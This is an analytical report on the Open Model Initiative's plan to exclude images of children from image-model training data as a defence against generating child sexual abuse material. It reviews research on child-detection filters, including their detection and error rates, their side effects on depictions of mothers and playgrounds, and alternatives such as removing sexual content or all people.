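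*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides the US legal definition of CSAM into two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. If a developer removes only the pictures that contain both, the model can still learn each part from other pictures and combine them. To prevent this, the developer has to remove at least one part completely from the training data, which also removes the CSAM.

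Removing all people from the training data would be even more drastic. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier team that did this and then could not get its model to produce any people. Such a model would be of little use to the artists and studios OMI wanted to serve.

Stability AI removed NSFW images from its training data in 2022. Stable Diffusion 3 revived the anger over that choice, and two weeks later OMI's founders launched their project. They chose to exclude images of children instead. The FAQ did not compare the two options, but excluding nudity would probably have lost OMI much of its support.

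A technical argument also supports OMI's choice. Creţu and colleagues studied the removal of children partly because "child" is a narrower and less ambiguous category than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. Stability AI had already had this problem with its NSFW filter.

Thorn, which develops tools for detecting CSAM, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with responsible technology, had already recommended something very close to OMI's rule. Their principles for companies that build or host generative models include removing children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, according to Creţu and colleagues. The commitment that companies signed is looser. Stability AI, in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, undertakes to address the risk "posed by having depictions of children alongside adult sexual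 content" in its training data. A company could meet that commitment by removing either kind of picture, or by keeping them in separate datasets for separate models.

Civitai also signed these principles, and Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024) covers the company's progress on them. If OMI had trained one model on both images of children and adult sexual content, Civitai would have struggled to reconcile the project with that pledge.

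Civitai, as a founder of OMI, also had good reason to want the rule to protect its reputation. In December 2023, Thiel had singled it out as a platform that was favoured by people making AI-generated pornography and lacked safety measures against images of children. Civitai did not respond to O'Brien and Hadero's request for comment. The same month, 404 Media reported that people were using the site to make images that "could be considered child pornography". None of OMI's public statements mentions this criticism.

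The FAQ also left out the privacy argument for excluding children, which does not depend on NSFW content. Salvaggio argues that nobody can predict how a child's image will be used once it is in a training set, and that a model may reproduce a real child's face. If OMI had also used this argument, its rule on children would have followed from its rule on likenesses, since a young child cannot give meaningful consent.

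### What a model without children would lose

It is hard to tell how many users objected to this rule in particular. Diffusion Digest's summary of the early reaction does not mention children. The rule still has clear practical drawbacks.

A model trained without images of children could not draw the children in a picture book, a school brochure or a family holiday scene. It would also do worse at historical scenes, because children worked in mills and on farms and stood in the crowds at most public events. A strict filter would remove a good deal of older art, including every Madonna and Child and most of the cherubs on painted ceilings. It would also remove many pictures in which children are incidental, such as photographs of beaches and markets, and the model could not learn from anything else in them. This should have mattered to Invoke, since many professional studios are paid to draw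 children.

Some users of image models reject this kind of restriction on principle. The Decoder reported that during the dispute over Stable Diffusion 2.0, a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a project to build models without such limits, argued that AI tools should be as unrestricted as an artist's brush. The comparison is weak because a brush, unlike a trained model, contains no information about what its subject looks like. Mostaque replied that no critic had explained why it made sense to release a model with both NSFW content and images of children.

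His challenge is hard to answer. An illustrator who works on both picture books and adult comics could use a different model for each with little inconvenience, but someone would have to pay for a second base model, and OMI planned only one. Under its plan, people who wanted to draw families would have had to find another model.

OMI generally suggested fine-tuning to anyone who missed an excluded ability. This is at least coherent for artists' styles, since each addition restores one style, but it works against the purpose of the rule on children. A publisher who fine-tuned the model on innocent pictures of children would restore the missing half of the combination, and anyone who obtained that version would have both halves. The publisher might have done nothing wrong and might not even realise that the combination was now possible.

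Users could also undo Stability AI's choice. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune NSFW content back into Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for unrestricted models. OMI's choice may have been slightly safer, because demand for NSFW add-ons was so strong that someone was almost certain to supply them quickly, though people also commonly want pictures of children for ordinary purposes.

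### What counts as a child

OMI did not give an age limit for the "depictions/representations of children" it meant to avoid. It also did not say what might justify an exception to its general rule or who would approve one. A volunteer sorting pictures could not have applied the rule consistently without more guidance.

Eighteen is the obvious age limit because the US legal definition uses it, but a photograph does not show anyone's date of birth. A strict volunteer would reject a photograph of 17-year-olds at their graduation, while another might take them for young adults. Even the Canadian specialists who checked Thiel's matches had a separate category for images in which they could not judge the person's age by eye.

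The rule is harder to apply to drawings. The word "representations" suggests that OMI meant to include them, and Creţu and colleagues count paintings, digital art and other fictional depictions in their definition of a child, because a model could learn the shape of a child's body from a sculpture and combine it with realistic skin from other pictures. However, laws on sexual drawings of fictional children differ between countries, and many cartoon characters have no clear age. OMI could not have treated cartoons as a marginal case, because its participants included the creator of Pony Diffusion.

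Creţu and colleagues include any part of a child's body in their definition, so that a model cannot learn about children's bodies from pictures that leave out the face. A volunteer could apply that to a close-up of a toddler's hand, but would find it harder to apply to a blurred figure at the back of a crowd.

Young-looking adults would have caused the most trouble, because OMI wanted to keep NSFW images. If it excluded every adult who might pass for 17, it would lose many legitimate pictures and skew how the model depicted adults. If it kept images of people whose age was unclear, some of the sexual ones might show minors, which would be real CSAM. Thiel warned that LAION-5B included many intimate pictures that had probably spread without the subjects' consent, and that viewers could not necessarily tell whether the subjects were adults.

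Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensics researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that she would never collect images from Reddit's adult forums for her own work. The site requires users there to be over 18, but she could not verify their ages. OMI would have had to find a source of adult images with reliable proof of age or take a risk that she would not. The FAQ did not mention this problem.

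## How well removing images of children from training data works

OMI never published a filter for images of children, but Creţu and colleagues built and tested one. Their paper appeared in December 2025, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2026. They studied the measure OMI had proposed, which they said nobody had yet evaluated, but they did not study an OMI model.

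### Finding the children

The researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting a child in an image, including in drawings and partial views. Some methods estimate age from a face, and others use a vision-language model to check whether the picture contains a child. Caption-based methods use only the caption, either searching it for words such as "toddler" or asking a language model whether it probably describes a child. They also combined the two approaches, flagging an image if either the picture or the caption suggested a child.

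They ran these detectors on two sets of images that people had already labelled. CC3M-10k contains 10,000 captioned web pictures of people, 1,675 of which show a child. It comes from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev and colleagues, 2025), whose best detector found 75.3% of the children. LAION-Face-2k contains 2,000 pictures from a LAION collection of images with faces, and 237 of them show a child.

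A detector's true positive rate is the share of child images that it correctly flags. Its false positive rate is the share of images without a child that it flags anyway. Both matter, because a detector that flagged everything would find every child and leave nothing to train on. These are the rates for the leading detector of each kind:

| Detector's input | Children found, CC3M-10k | Wrongly flagged, CC3M-10k | Children found, LAION-Face-2k | Wrongly flagged, LAION-Face-2k |
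|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions alone are a poor way to find images of children. On CC3M-10k, a search for the words "child" and "children" found only about a tenth of the child images. Adding captions to the image detector helped, but on CC3M-10k the last six percentage points of detection more than tripled the false positive rate. One reason is that the combined method looks for strings of letters rather than whole words, so "brat" matches "celebration".

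Even these rates make detection look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers excluded 78 images whose labellers disagreed about whether they showed a child. *Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) reported a much better detection rate of 99.0%, but according to Creţu and colleagues it did not count drawings as children, and the only images of children it tested had captions containing words such as "children" or "family". OMI's project had too many cartoons to rely on that figure.

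### What the filter would do to 100 million images

CC3M-10k comes from CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million web images. If OMI had collected 100 million images with the same proportions as CC3M, about 41.9 million would show people, and 16.9% of those, or 7.1 million, would show a child. A filter that found 93.9% of the child images would miss about 430,000.

The same filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, so it would discard about 27 million of OMI's images, and only about a quarter of those would show a child. Roughly 12 million would be pictures of adults. The other 8 million or so would show no people, and the filter would presumably reject many of them because of a word in the caption.

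OMI could probably have afforded to remove images of children. Creţu and colleagues labelled 34.3 million LAION-Face images in nine days on eight A100s, processors that many AI developers use. At that speed, they would need about 26 days for 100 million. The method that found the most children in LAION-Face-2k relied on commercial services and would have cost about $23,400 for the whole collection, so the researchers chose a cheaper one that found 87.3% of them. Time becomes a more serious obstacle with billions of images. Labelling LAION's main English-language collection one image at a time would take 10 to 476 years, depending on the method.

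People could also check the images by eye. If 100 OMI volunteers each judged one picture a second, checking 100 million pictures would take each of them about 280 hours. Checking only the pictures the filter flagged would take each volunteer about 75 hours. That would keep many harmless pictures in the training data, but it would not find any of the children the filter had missed.

### Training with and without the filter

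Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without the filter. They kept the starting weights, the order of the images and the random noise the same, so that any difference in the results would come from the filtering. Because they could not lawfully test whether the models produced CSAM, they tested for images of a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. More than 1,100 people recruited online judged the results of the main experiments, with at least three people rating each image.

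The researchers concluded that current child filtering offers limited protection if the developer keeps the model's weights private and none if the weights are public, even with a perfect filter. OMI planned to publish its weights.

The experiments were small by commercial standards. The larger training set had 34.3 million images, while the original Stable Diffusion was trained on a collection of billions. The experiments also used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, which dates from 2022. The researchers expect similar results with newer designs but did not test any. They also argue that the filter would be less protective with a larger dataset, because the same miss rate would leave more pictures of children in the training data.

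Using glasses as a stand-in for sexual content is a more serious limitation, because glasses change a face much less than sexual content changes a whole picture. The researchers acknowledge that a model's ability to produce one may differ from its ability to produce the other. This makes the result for closed models less certain than the result for open-weight models, which depends mainly on fine-tuning being able to add what a model lacks.

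Later work supports the assumption that models can combine what they have learned separately. In *Position* (2026), Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still produce images of blonde people wearing glasses. Thorn had helped write the recommendation that OMI's rule resembled, but *Position* leaves open whether removing even 99.9% of the unwanted images would be enough.

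Kale and colleagues also explain that nearly everyone in this field has to use stand-ins because US law forbids researchers and developers to generate CSAM, even to test a safeguard. The police are allowed to, but may lack the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run such tests securely. A July 2026 WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes a way to check a model for harmful abilities without generating any images. If this method proves reliable, researchers could test a filter like OMI's more directly.

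### Playgrounds, mothers and women

Users had worried that OMI's exclusions would narrow what the model could draw. Creţu and colleagues found little sign of this when they used a standard quality score to compare generated images with real ones from four test collections. They found a significant change in only two of eight comparisons, both small declines in the CC3M model. But the score averages over thousands of subjects, so a large loss in a few of them may not show.

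The researchers therefore looked separately at three subjects that often appear with children. They generated 50 images of each with every model and asked people to rate them.

After filtering, the LAION-Face model became much worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and in a playground that face usually belongs to a child, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. The CC3M model showed no significant decline, probably because more than half of CC3M's images contain no people, which left it enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

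Raters judged the oldest person in the "mother" images to be about 12 years older after filtering in the CC3M model and about 9 years older in the LAION-Face model. This is probably because young mothers often appear in photographs with their children, and the filter removes those photographs. The researchers also had the impression that the filtered models showed more mothers with head coverings, but they did not measure this.

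Filtering had less effect on the results for "woman". The filtered LAION-Face model produced more paintings and other stylised pictures of women, but neither model made women significantly older. The paper's introduction says young women became harder to produce for both "mother" and "woman", but its detailed results support this only for "mother".

A less aggressive filter solved some of these problems but created others. On LAION-Face-2k, the false positive rate fell from 18.1% to 7.8%, while the share of children found fell by only about one percentage point. Mothers in the resulting model's pictures were no longer significantly older than those in the unfiltered model's, and women were no longer more stylised. On CC3M, however, a similar change led to fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Better detectors would therefore reduce the side effects but probably not eliminate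 them.

The users' fears were partly justified, but the measured losses were in subjects close to childhood, not in general image quality. Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to restore subjects such as playgrounds, because more examples would survive the filter. They do not expect it to correct the age of mothers in the model's images, because the filter would still remove young mothers more often than older ones.

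### What the rule could still do

How much the missed images matter depends on the filter's purpose. A model could learn what children look like from the 430,000 images left in the example above, so a filter meant to prevent that would have to be close to perfect. A filter meant to protect privacy can miss 6% of the images and still mostly succeed, because every child whose picture it removes is better off. Caetano and colleagues propose removing children's images for similar reasons, warning that datasets scraped from the web can expose children to exploitation, profiling and tracking.

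A filter that removes images of children might also remove real abuse images that are missing from hash lists, because it is meant to detect any child. But Creţu and colleagues could not legally test their detectors on such images, so nobody knows how many the filter would catch.

The rule could also have made the base model much less likely to generate images of children for users who made no special effort to get them. This would have been useful in a model that kept its NSFW abilities, because a user who wanted a picture of an adult could otherwise get one of someone who looked under 18.

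The best evidence comes from *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Adobe Research. The researchers removed images showing any of 11 kinds of content, including children, weapons and copyrighted characters, which made up roughly 38% of a 12-million-image collection. When asked directly for excluded content, the model trained on the full collection produced it 56.4% of the time, and the model trained on the filtered collection produced it 5.9% of the time. These are averages across all 11 categories, so the rate for children could be higher or lower. The filtered model also followed harmless prompts less well, scoring 79.3 on one standard test, compared with 84.2 for the unfiltered model.

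### Removing sexual content or all people instead

Removing sexual content takes far fewer images out of the training data than removing images of children does. The child filter removed 27.2% of CC3M. Safety filtering removed 2.1% of the images in *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, leaving 118.6 million. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filters for sexual and violent images removed about 5%, even though the company had set them to catch nearly everything. Black Forest Labs (2026), which develops the open-weight FLUX models, filters out several kinds of nude and pornographic material along with known CSAM, then uses fine-tuning to suppress unwanted concepts further.

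This kind of filtering also has limits. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a recent type of image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, which included nudity, sexual content and violence. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs.) When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe in a test made up mostly of prompts intended to elicit such images. Removing every image the filter flagged reduced this only to 16.6%. Nudity and sexual content were the categories most sensitive to the training data, so filtering should work better on them than on most others.

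Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality, but their averaged scores could miss the kind of change that Creţu and colleagues found in images of mothers and playgrounds. The benefit was also fragile, since further training on only harmless pictures raised the cleanest model's unsafe share to 25.3%.

Filtering sexual content also affects how a model depicts women. OpenAI found that its filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, and that a filtered model asked for "a ceo" showed almost only men. OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had removed most often. OMI could have used the same method to offset the loss of pictures of younger mothers, if enough pictures of them without their children remained. For its next model, OpenAI relaxed its broadest filters,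 partly to reduce this bias, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

Removing all images of people is more reliable, because the detector does not have to judge age. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), the earlier team whose model could not produce people, tuned their filter in *GLIDE* to miss fewer than 1% of the images with people. However, their model also became worse at simple symbols such as an orange triangle, perhaps because it had fewer training images. If people appeared in the same proportion of OMI's 100 million images as in CC3M, this filter would discard at least 42 million of them.

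Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose keeping all the images but separating what the model learns from them. During training, they split the caption of each restricted picture in two. For a photograph of a child on a beach, the word "child" would go to a removable part of the network and the description of the beach to a part that stays. The developer deletes the removable part before release. The resulting model produced restricted content 13.3% of the time, more often than the filtered model, but it recovered more than half of the lost score for following harmless prompts. The main experiments did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the deleted knowledge. With this method, OMI could have kept its pictures of beaches and playgrounds, but it would have had to train on the photographs of real children that its rule was meant to exclude.
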